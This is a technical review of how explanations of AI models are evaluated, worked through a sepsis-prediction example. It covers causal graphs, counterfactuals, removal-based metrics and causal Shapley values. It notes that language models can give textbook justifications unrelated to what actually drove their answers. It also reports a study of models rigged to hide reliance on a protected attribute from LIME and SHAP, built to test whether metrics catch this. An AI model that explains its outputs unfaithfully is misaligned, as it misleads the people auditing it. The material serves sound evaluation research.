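# Experts' Causal Knowledge as Ground Truth for Judging Explanations of AI Models

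## What is an explanation of a model, and what is a causal graph?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why models produce the outputs they do. Its methods give explanations in several forms, from a number for each input to a paragraph of prose, and two methods can explain the same model differently. To decide between them, an evaluator needs something to check them against. One proposal is to use causal knowledge. When people already know what causes an outcome and through which steps, they can score an explanation by comparing it with that knowledge.

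### Four ways to explain a sepsis warning

Sepsis is organ failure that sets in when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Hospitals want to catch it early, so researchers have built many models that predict it from patients' records. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for explanations written by language models, includes one such prediction task. The model receives a list of timed measurements and medicines from a patient's first two hours in an emergency department, and predicts whether the patient is at high risk of developing sepsis within 12 hours. Suppose the explained model, meaning the model whose behaviour is in question, predicts high risk. A doctor who asks why could get four kinds of reply.

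An attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. Take a toy model with two inputs, heart rate and temperature, that gives the average patient a 10% risk. With only this patient's heart rate filled in, the risk is 20%. With only the temperature it is 30%, and with both it is 60%. Heart rate adds 10 points if it enters first and 30 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20. Temperature adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values sum to 50, the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) gives this as a general property of SHAP. Averaged over many patients, attributions also describe a model as a whole. In *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*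 (2021), mean arterial pressure made the largest overall contribution to the predictions, followed by heart rate. Attributions can be hard to use at a bedside. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a SHAP value of 0.12 for "age".

A concept effect is the change in the model's output when someone changes the value of a concept in the input, such as age. This edit is easy in a table of measurements, where age is one field. It is harder in a doctor's free-text note, where the patient's age may show in a stated number, a mention of grandchildren and a list of old operations, which all have to change together.

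Language models can also explain their predictions in prose. Havaldar and colleagues describe two models that both correctly predict high risk. One explanation cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, while the other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a checklist for inflammation throughout the body. Clinicians would prefer the second explanation, but their preference doesn't show that it accurately describes what the model computed, because a model can write a textbook justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

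The remaining kind of explanation identifies the parts inside the network that produce its output. Researchers test such explanations by altering a part and observing what changes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets out a strict test for one such claim, that the computation which writes a model's explanation has access to whatever drove its answer. The experimenter adds a cue naming a wrong option to a multiple-choice prompt, having measured that the cue affects the answer. At one site in the network, the experimenter then replaces the internal representation of that cue with that of a different cue. The claim holds for that site only if the explanation shifts towards the new cue, and by more than it does after a matched swap that carries no information about which cue was there.

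### Causes drawn as arrows

Each of these explanations amounts to a causal claim. If heart rate earned 20 points of a risk score, then a different heart rate should have produced a different score. Statisticians and computer scientists have a standard notation for such claims, the causal graph: variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect, with no route that leads back to its starting point. The technical name is directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Here is a small one, much simpler than real physiology:

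infection → blood pressure → lactate

infection → fever

Lactate builds up in the bloodstream when tissues get too little blood. In this graph, a serious infection lowers blood pressure, and low blood pressure raises lactate. Infection is therefore a direct cause of low blood pressure and an indirect cause of high lactate. Blood pressure is a mediator because it lies on the path from infection to lactate.

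*Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that whether a cause is "direct" depends on which variables the graph includes. Removing blood pressure from the graph makes infection a direct cause of lactate. So two doctors can draw different arrows while agreeing completely about the body. Missing arrows matter at least as much as the ones drawn. Leaving out an arrow from fever to lactate, as this graph does, is a claim that cooling the patient would not change lactate. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022), a guide to drawing these graphs with health experts, recommends starting with every variable joined to every other and asking which arrows can be removed.

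Patients with a fever will still tend to have high lactate, because infection causes both. A common cause of two variables is a confounder when the question is whether one of them affects the other.

### Observing a value and setting it

Because of confounders, observing that a variable has some value differs from setting it to that value. In an imaginary group of 200 patients, half have severe infections and half have mild ones. Severity influences who gets early antibiotics, and both severity and antibiotics influence who develops organ failure.

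| Infection | Treated | Organ failure among treated | Untreated | Organ failure among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All (200) | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Antibiotics reduce organ failure in both severe and mild cases, but they look harmful in the observed data because doctors gave them mostly to the sickest patients. Of the treated patients, 33% had organ failure, against 20% of the untreated. If the hospital treated everyone, 40% of the 100 severe cases and 5% of the 100 mild cases would have organ failure, which is 45 patients in 200, or 22.5%. If it treated no one, 60 severe and 10 mild cases would have organ failure, or 35%.

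The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(failure | antibiotics) is the probability of failure among patients observed to be on antibiotics, here 0.33. P(failure | do(antibiotics)) is the probability of failure if someone intervenes and gives antibiotics to every patient, here 0.225. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable being set and leaves the other arrows in place. Once the hospital treats everyone, severity no longer affects who gets treated.

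We needed the graph as well as the table to get that answer. Splitting the patients by severity was correct because severity is a confounder. If the rows had stood for blood pressure an hour after treatment, which is a mediator, the same arithmetic would have hidden any part of the benefit that comes through blood pressure. The directions of the arrows can't be read from the table, and in medicine they often come from doctors.

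The distinction matters for the sepsis task. Havaldar and colleagues worked with clinicians to compile nine criteria for a good explanation, including that staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics within the first two hours. Such an order is strong evidence of sepsis because it shows that a clinician already suspects a serious infection, but it does not cause sepsis. An attribution that gives the order a large score could therefore describe the model accurately while misleading readers about the disease. Much of the argument over scoring depends on whether an evaluator is judging correctness about the model or about the disease.

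### What would have happened to this patient

A graph shows which variables depend on which, and leaves open by how much. A structural causal model, or SCM, adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the noise, the unobserved influences that the equations leave out. For part of the graph above, with infection on a scale from 0 to 3, the equations might be:

blood pressure = 90 − 10 × infection + u₁

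lactate = 1 + 0.1 × (90 − blood pressure) + u₂

The two u terms are the noise, and each averages zero. The equations can be used to work out a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Suppose a patient has infection level 2, blood pressure 65 and lactate 4, and we want to know what the lactate would have been without the infection. Pearl's procedure has three steps. The first step, abduction, recovers the noise from the observed values. The equation for blood pressure gives 70 and the patient had 65, so u₁ is −5. The equation for lactate gives 3.5 and the patient had 4, so u₂ is 0.5. The second step, action, sets infection to 0. The third step, prediction, runs the equations again with the same noise, which gives a blood pressure of 85 and a lactate of 2.

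An average uninfected patient in this model has a lactate of 1. This patient's counterfactual lactate is 2 because their pressure runs a little low and their lactate a little high for reasons unrelated to the infection, and those reasons would still apply without it. A structural counterfactual is the complete altered record, with every downstream value recomputed and all noise held fixed.

This gives concept effects an exact definition. Write f for the explained model, x for the original input and x′ for its structural counterfactual after a concept C changes from c to c′. For one patient the effect is f(x′) − f(x). Over a whole population it is

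E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E stands for the average. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use these two quantities as the right answers when they grade explanations of language models. Setting infection to 0 and leaving blood pressure at 65 would give the model a different record, and in general a different effect.

### Ground truth, and why explanations seldom have one

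In measurement, ground truth is the value that an evaluator trusts more than the instrument under test. It need not be perfect. Doctors regard urine culture as the gold standard for diagnosing urinary infections, yet contaminated samples produce false positives and earlier antibiotics can produce false negatives. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, followed 431 suspected episodes at an Australian children's hospital. Cultures grew nothing in 57% of the episodes where the child was already on antibiotics, compared with 31% where the child was not. Sepsis has no objective gold standard, as Agard and colleagues note, so Havaldar and colleagues used a rule that they checked with a sepsis clinician. The rule labels a patient high-risk if staff drew a blood culture or gave antibiotics for at least two hours, organ function deteriorated by a set amount,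 and the temperature reached 38°C.

That label is rough, but evaluators can use it to check whether a prediction was right, whereas nothing that happens on the ward will show that heart rate deserved 20 points of the risk score. Yang, Du and Hu (2019) add in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that people want different things from an explanation. An engineer working on a self-driving car may need a detailed one, while its driver needs a short one. Users' satisfaction can't settle whether an explanation is right either, because the explanation people like best may not describe how the system works. Evaluators have therefore relied on substitutes, such as checking whether several methods agree, or removal-based metrics, which delete the inputs an explanation ranks highly and measure how the output changes.

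Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that a ground truth does exist, namely the structural causal model (SCM) that governs the system in question, and that the field has no consensus because researchers have hardly looked for it. Karimi supports this with two theorems: the true SCM is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions, and no other SCM answers all six correctly. The second theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, because Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true SCM and assumes that any two SCMs differ on at least one of the six questions. Karimi calls the result a "normative ideal" and grants that people rarely have such complete causal knowledge in practice. The paper still frames the problem usefully by showing that explanations could have right answers if someone knew the causal structure.

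### The proposal and its difficulties

The proposal is to score explanations against a causal structure that somebody already knows, and it has two versions. In the first, domain experts such as doctors draw a graph of what leads to what, called an expert causal graph, and evaluators score an explanation by how well it fits. In a looser variant, used in the sepsis task, the experts list what a good explanation should mention, without claiming that every item is a cause. In the second version, the makers of a benchmark invent the causal structure and generate the test data from it. Toker and colleagues did this for posts on a medical forum. In their benchmark, a disease determines the symptoms, and a language model turns the symptoms into a post. They know every equation because they wrote it, but they say they did not intend their SCMs to mirror the true causes in the world. Evaluators therefore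 have to choose between certainty about an artificial world and experts' beliefs about the real one.

The experts' version is open to more doubt. An expert's arrow may be wrong, in which case a correct explanation would score lower. Experts may also disagree with one another, and their judgments can differ from the literature. Rodrigues and colleagues split 20 people, including patients, clinicians and researchers, into three groups, each considering a different outcome. One group discussed what could confound the effect of online consultations on hospital use, and the research team separately compiled a list from the literature. Seven confounders appeared on both lists, six only on the literature list and two only on the experts' list. Either version may also be hard to scale. People in a workshop can work through a graph of fifteen or twenty variables, but a large language model has billions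 of internal parts and answers questions on subjects for which nobody has drawn a graph.

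## What is wrong with scoring explanations by removing inputs?

If an explanation ranks lactate first among the reasons for a sepsis warning, then hiding the lactate value from the model should lower the predicted risk more than hiding any other input. Removal-based metrics score explanations by checking this. They need no experts or extra annotation, and they test the explained model itself, including patterns it relies on that an expert would never think to look for. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a model that labels a picture "car" partly because it shows a road. An evaluator who compares the explanation with a box that people drew around the car will mark the explanation down for highlighting the road, although the road did influence the prediction. In their university lecture *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) rate removal as the best way to test whether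 an explanation is correct about the model.

Evaluators usually can't remove an input outright, because most models need a value in every field. They overwrite the input with another value instead, so the score depends on the replacement and how the model reacts to it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two metrics that are still widely used. In one of them, deletion, the evaluator replaces the inputs one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. Suppose a sepsis model has four inputs and gives a patient a risk of 0.80, and the evaluator replaces each input with the average patient's value. Explanation A ranks the inputs lactate, temperature, heart rate, age, and explanation B ranks them in the reverse order.

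| Inputs overwritten | Risk, following A | Risk, following B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The deletion score is the area under this curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. Each step covers a quarter of the axis, so its area is a quarter of the average of the risks at its two ends. For A, the four averages are 0.60, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11, so the total area is about 0.29. For B, it is about 0.60. A lower score is better, because removing the inputs that a good explanation ranks highest makes the output fall sharply early on.

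In insertion, the evaluator starts with every input overwritten and restores them in order of rank, and a larger area is better. Following A, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.45, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80, for an area of 0.60. These are B's deletion numbers in reverse order, because restoring inputs in A's order produces the same records as deleting them in B's order. With images, evaluators often use different fillers for the two curves, in which case this symmetry no longer holds.

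Researchers who work on text often use a shorter version. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, introduced two scores for it. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the evaluator removes the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator keeps only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. In the sepsis example, if A's top two inputs count as its explanation, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. *ERASER* calls the measurement of faithfulness "a topic ripe for additional research".

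### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing an input can produce data unlike the ordinary records and photographs a model learned from. Replacing a temperature of 39.5°C with 37°C while leaving the heart rate at 130 produces an unusual patient record, and painting over most of a photograph produces a much more unusual image. Models can behave erratically on such data, so a drop in the output may come from the strangeness of the input and not from the lost information.

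Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of the photographs correctly. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures overwritten in the same way reached 63.53%. The overwritten pictures still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

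Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method under test, overwrites the top 10% with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The evaluator repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. An explanation method counts as better if accuracy falls more sharply. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition to average out chance differences.

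Three common methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) had all appeared to work when the model was not retrained. After retraining, they did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector that does not use the model. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

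But ROAR scores a retrained network, not the one that somebody wanted explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. Their own toy experiment shows that the inputs a model uses can differ from those that carry information about the label. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried such information, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative inputs on top. When they removed inputs in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until the informative inputs began to go. However, all 16 inputs in these data share a common source of noise, and a linear model fitted to them puts weight on the 12 uninformative inputs because it can use them to cancel the noise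 in the other four. The original model therefore did depend on those 12 inputs, and the quick fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected that, whereas ROAR correctly measured how informative the inputs were in the data.

Retraining also introduces distortions. If an explanation picks out an insect precisely, painting over it leaves an insect-shaped hole. Covert and Lee point out that a new network can learn to predict the label from the hole's shape, so accuracy stays high and the precise explanation scores poorly. Smooth explanations also seem to have an unearned advantage. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than a new method with sharper ones. When the researchers smoothed the new method's maps, its ROAR results became similar to those of the other two,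 even though smoothing a map cannot add any knowledge of the model. A likely explanation is that a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and also in ROAD, a later variant meant to fix it.

### The choice of filler

Evaluators who don't retrain the model have to choose the filler carefully. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because the classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. They also mention that the blurred start raises the insertion scores of every method they compared, so scores from papers with different fillers are not comparable.

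A filler should destroy the information in an input and still leave the picture looking normal. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that these aims conflict: the fillers that remove information most efficiently also push pictures away from the training data fastest. It therefore looked for a reasonable compromise. It also found that insertion scores vary less with the filler than deletion scores do, and attributed this to a weakness of the insertion test. An insertion curve starts with a picture far outside the training data, so the best scores go to whichever method makes the picture resemble the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the filler.

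The evaluator can also resample, replacing a patient's temperature with one from a randomly chosen patient and averaging over many draws. Each temperature is realistic, but its combination with the patient's other values may not be. To make the combination realistic, the evaluator has to draw from patients whose other values are similar. Covert and Lee say that this gives the model's best-effort prediction from partial information, but that it is difficult to implement.

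Practice has changed little. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) still replaces removed inputs with the dataset's average colour for both curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) scores explanations with two fillers and measures how much the results change. This is an improvement because it shows readers the sensitivity, but it doesn't settle which result to believe when the two differ.

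### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose a record holds two temperature readings, one from the ear and one from the forehead, and the explained model uses only the ear reading. A correct explanation ranks the ear reading first. ROAR removes that reading and trains a new model, which learns to use the forehead reading instead. Accuracy hardly drops, so the correct explanation scores badly. Resampling the ear reading from patients with a similar forehead reading fails in a similar way. Patients with a forehead reading of 39.5°C mostly have an ear reading close to that, so the replacement is almost the same as the original value and the model's output barely changes. Replacing the ear reading with the average does give the right result here, but it creates an implausible patient who has a fever according to the forehead reading and none according to the ear reading.

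So the repairs for one problem make another worse. Also, if the explained model uses the higher of the two readings, overwriting only one of them barely changes its output, so both look irrelevant.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under ROAR may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs has been removed, and they recommend measuring accuracy at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. This worked on their toy data but is harder with photographs, since a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy. Covert and Lee call that figure "suspiciously high" and suspect that networks trained on masked pictures rely more on confounders.

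### Explanations built the same way as the test

RISE, the explanation method in Petsiuk and colleagues' paper, covers random parts of a picture and records how the model's output changes. The paper evaluates it with the same kind of measurement, so RISE's good results are weaker evidence than they would be if the test were independent of the method.

The overlap between an explanation method and the metric can be close enough to decide the ranking. Covert and Lee report that when evaluators delete inputs by replacing them with zeros, a version of SHAP that also uses zeros beats a version that draws its replacements from the data. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the same point about Value Zeroing, a method that sets parts of a language model's input representation to zero and records the effect. If the metric tracks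 the change in the predicted probability, no other method should in theory beat Value Zeroing. The paper's metric instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken the advantage.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, put the argument in mathematical form. Many metrics check how well an explanation's numbers predict the model's outputs on artificial records near the real one. For any such metric, one can define an explanation method that minimises the error it measures, and that method will score best by construction. If the metric uses squared error and the artificial records are made by adding random noise to the real one, the best-scoring method is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to those records. A different way of generating the records gives SHAP.

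Rawal and colleagues then tested whether this does harm. They built models for credit and criminal-justice data that decide by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, when given real records. The models are rigged so that LIME or SHAP reports an irrelevant decoy as the most important input. A sound metric should rate an explanation that names the protected attribute above one that names the decoy. Of two removal-style metrics tried on ten such cases, the one that perturbs the supposedly important inputs failed in three, and the one that perturbs the supposedly unimportant inputs failed in seven, an overall failure rate of 50%. Their own alternative, AXE, uses only real records and passed all ten. These models are a worst case because they were designed to deceive, but an auditor would most want a metric to work in such cases.

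Scoring explanations by removing inputs can be partly defended if, as Covert and Lee suggest, each metric is treated as a formal version of some user's question. For example, a doctor who wants to know what the model would have predicted from an average lactate value should use that value as the filler in both the explanation and the test. This defence fails when researchers use one filler to declare one method the best overall, even though the methods answer different questions.

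Some papers, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, build explanations by optimising the curves directly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) did this for the insertion curve to examine what the model computes internally when the score is high. It concludes that a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are sufficient for the prediction along that particular sequence of altered pictures. This is a much narrower claim than saying that the model used those pixels in the same way on the original picture.

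### Metrics that disagree, and a test for them

The metrics also rank methods differently, as one would expect from these problems. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), RISE led on insertion, while the paper's own method, HSIC, led on deletion. The paper attributes this to how concentrated the maps are, which has little to do with faithfulness. Sharp maps do well on deletion because the score drops fast once the key region is removed, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they restore some useful context early.

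When two metrics disagree, an evaluator has to test the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed a measure for this called diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. A metric that scores at random gets 0.5. To measure diagnosticity, an evaluator must already know which explanation in each pair is more faithful.

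*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes such pairs for explanations in prose. It changes one of a language model's facts, usually by stating the new fact in the prompt. In one copy of the model, the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

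They compared six metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Several metrics apply removal to the model's written reasoning instead of its input. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue. For these three, a larger fall in the model's confidence in its answer counts as a sign of faithfulness. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and a larger fall counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. Simulatability measures whether a second model can guess the answer better when given the explanation. CC-SHAP uses SHAP values to check whether the words that mattered for the answer also mattered for the explanation. The table shows the diagnosticity of each metric on three tasks, with Qwen's figure before Gemma's.

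| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
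| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

A removal metric performed best, and most of the others were close to chance. Part of the gap comes from how finely each metric scores. Simulatability gives all-or-nothing scores, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava made Filler Tokens all-or-nothing too, its result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

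The earlier problems with fillers also appeared here. Early Answering keeps the first third of the characters, so the text often ends mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava cut the reasoning at a more natural point, the gap between the two models narrowed on three of the four tasks. The original version of Filler Tokens replaces every character with three dots, but the test did better on most tasks when a single set of three dots replaced the whole explanation.

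These known answers are reliable only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. On fact-checking, it nearly always was. On a fourth task, analogies about capital cities, the faithful explanation was more predictable less than half the time. They call those results unreliable, so the table omits them. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves so that each pair would differ on the edited fact. An explanation that contradicts a fact in the prompt ought to be easy to catch. The multi-step questions are probably a better guide to harder cases, because their two explanations share much of their wording. On those questions, only Filler Tokens scored clearly above 0.5 on both models.

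One way to avoid strange inputs is to intervene inside the network. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values with values from another run, to check whether the same parts of the network matter for the answer and the explanation. The paper describes this as a promising improvement on existing tests.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations of all kinds. They also cite several studies that tested such metrics and found many widely used ones unreliable and unstable. They blame this on the lack of an external reference to check the scores against. They argue that removing inputs works much better on artificial data made for the purpose. For example,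 a computer can draw a bird without its wings and leave no grey patch in the picture. To remove a value from a real patient's record as cleanly, an evaluator would have to know which other values depend on it.

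## How is causal knowledge turned into a score?

An evaluator who has a causal graph can check an explanation without deleting any inputs. Structure matching checks whether the explanation's top-ranked inputs are causes of the outcome in the graph. Effect matching compares the explanation's numbers with effects calculated from a structural causal model (SCM). Criteria matching compares the explanation's statements with a list of facts that experts use. These methods score different properties of an explanation, and even one method can give two answers, as a small example shows.

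### One prediction, two correct answers

Let A be the severity of a patient's infection, B the fall in blood pressure that follows, and Y the damage to the patient's organs. Each has a scale on which the average patient is at 0. The SCM is

B = 2A + noise

Y = A + 3B + noise

The infection damages organs both directly and by lowering blood pressure. The model being explained learned the second equation and predicts f = A + 3B. For a patient with A = 1 and B = 2, it predicts 7, compared with 0 for the average patient.

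How much of the 7 belongs to each input? Going by the model's formula, A contributes 1 and B contributes 3 × 2 = 6. These are the direct effects. But blood pressure fell by 2 only because the infection was at 1, so we could also trace the change back to its root and give A 7 and B 0. (If B had been 3, the extra 1 would have come from noise, and B would have kept a credit of 3.)

Both answers add up to 7, and the graph alone doesn't determine which is right, so an evaluator has to specify which effect is meant. The direct effects are the right choice for checking how the model uses its inputs, and the root is the right choice for finding what started this patient's decline.

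### Structure matching

Structure matching mostly leaves out the sizes of the numbers. Suppose the record also includes lactate, which rises when blood pressure falls but in this example does no damage itself. An explanation whose top two inputs are blood pressure and lactate includes one of the two causes. Its precision, the share of its top inputs that are causes, is 1/2. Its recall, the share of the causes that are among its top inputs, is also 1/2. Another common score is the total credit given to the true causes, according to an online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre. If the explanation is itself a graph, evaluators can count the arrows that differ from those in the experts' graph. This count is called the structural Hamming distance.

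The result depends on which inputs the answer key includes. If it includes every cause, the explanations "A 1, B 6" and "A 7, B 0" both rank a correct input first. If it includes only root causes, "A 1, B 6" fails because it ranks blood pressure (B) first.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, show how much this choice matters. Their explanation method passes credit back along the arrows of a graph, so in our example it would give A 7 and B 0. They applied it to a network that detects whether immune cells have been exposed to interferon, a signalling protein. Their method beat two standard ones when the key consisted of genes that regulate the response, but lost when the key consisted of all the genes whose activity differed between exposed and unexposed cells. In one cell type, 63% of its top 50 genes were in the second key, compared with 98% for DeepSHAP,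 a version of SHAP for neural networks.

Structure matching also works poorly for diagnosis, where many inputs are effects of the disease. Fever is an effect of infection, so a key that lists only causes would lower the score of every explanation that mentions fever. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out a similar problem with do-Shapley values, which measure how setting each input would change the outcome itself. If all the inputs are effects of the outcome, none of them gets any credit.

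### Effect matching

Effect matching takes the sizes of effects into account. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises B by 2, so A's total effect on the prediction is 7. Raising B from 0 to 2 has a total effect of 6. The two totals add up to 13, but the prediction rose by only 7, because both include the 6 points that A contributes through B. An attribution whose parts must add up to 7 therefore can't match both totals.

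| Explanation | Average error against direct effects (1, 6) | Average error against total effects (7, 6) | Same order as total effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 6 | 0 | 3 | No |
| A 7, B 0 | 6 | 3 | Yes |

The two explanations have the same error when compared with the total effects, even though they disagree completely about this patient. Michiels and colleagues compare rankings for this reason. Toker and colleagues measure both error and order in their benchmark of medical posts.

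Evaluators who only want direct effects can use a model whose formula they can read, like f here, and don't need a causal graph. DFKI lists this as a separate test, usually done with linear regressions, decision trees or small networks with hand-set parameters.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method* (Smith, 2023) extended effect matching to explanations that describe a small change that would flip the model's decision. Smith invented three SCMs for students' results, each with seven inputs such as grades and age, and for each SCM trained a model to predict whether a student's result would reach the mean. The tool DiCE then proposed 30 changes that flipped the model's predictions, and Smith applied Pearl's three steps by hand to find what each change would do in the SCM.

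In 10 of the 30 cases, the SCM's outcome conflicted with the model's prediction. In one, DiCE lowered one grade from 77.0 to 69.2 and raised another from 51.3 to 53.4. The model predicted that the student would fall below the mean. In the SCM, however, raising the second grade also raises a third. This adds about half a point and leaves the result at 79.08, just above the mean of 79.07.

Five of the conflicts came from one SCM, and in all five DiCE had changed an input that has no effect on the result. Smith's table seems to miss two more conflicts from this SCM, where DiCE changed only an input that is not in the equation for the result. The result should have stayed at 64.1, below the mean, but the table gives 73.1.

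Smith considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. A conflict shows that a student who followed DiCE's advice would not get the promised result, but DiCE may still have described the model correctly, since the proposed change did flip the prediction.

### Criteria matching

Criteria matching suits explanations in prose. For our patient, experts might list three facts: the infection damages organs, low blood pressure damages organs, and the infection lowered the blood pressure. An explanation that attributes the damage only to low blood pressure covers one of these facts. If it also states that the infection lowered the blood pressure, it covers two and describes a causal path that the numbers 1 and 6 can't represent. Havaldar and colleagues' sepsis score is a form of criteria matching.

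An older approach compares the explanation with a reference text written by a person. DFKI's catalogue mentions BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. These scores work poorly for causal claims because "the infection lowered the blood pressure" and "the blood pressure lowered the infection" contain the same words.

Criteria matching gives higher scores to explanations that agree with experts. The catalogue calls this agreement "plausibility" and reserves "fidelity" for comparisons with data that allow only one valid reason for each label. Criteria matching can therefore reward a textbook reason that the model didn't use. The catalogue mentions scoring only cases where the model's prediction is correct and confident, but this is a partial safeguard because a model can make correct, confident predictions for bad reasons.

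### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Some explanation methods take causal knowledge as an input. Ordinary SHAP counts every order of the inputs equally. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user give some orders more weight. In their main version, only orders in which causes enter before their effects count. Write v(S) for the model's average output when we know only the inputs in S. For our patient the values are

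A: v(A) − v(nothing) = 7 − 0 = 7

B: v(A, B) − v(A) = 7 − 7 = 0

Knowing that A is 1 is enough to expect a B of 2, so the average prediction has already reached 7 before B enters.

Frye and colleagues also let effects enter before their causes, which tests whether a cause influences the outcome other than through those effects. They simulated a college that admits 62% of men and 38% of women only because the two groups apply to different departments. In a second simulation, men also benefit from referrals that the data don't record. When department entered before gender, gender correctly got no credit in the first simulation and some credit in the second, where the process was unfair. Ordinary Shapley values can't distinguish the two cases because they generally give gender some credit in both.

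Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept all the orders and changed v. In their version, v(S) is the model's average output when someone sets the inputs in S to the patient's values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

If A enters first, A again gets 7 and B gets 0. If B enters first, setting the blood pressure doesn't change the infection, so B gets 6 and A gets the remaining 1. On average, A gets 4 and B gets 3. The method can also split A's 4 into a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 3.

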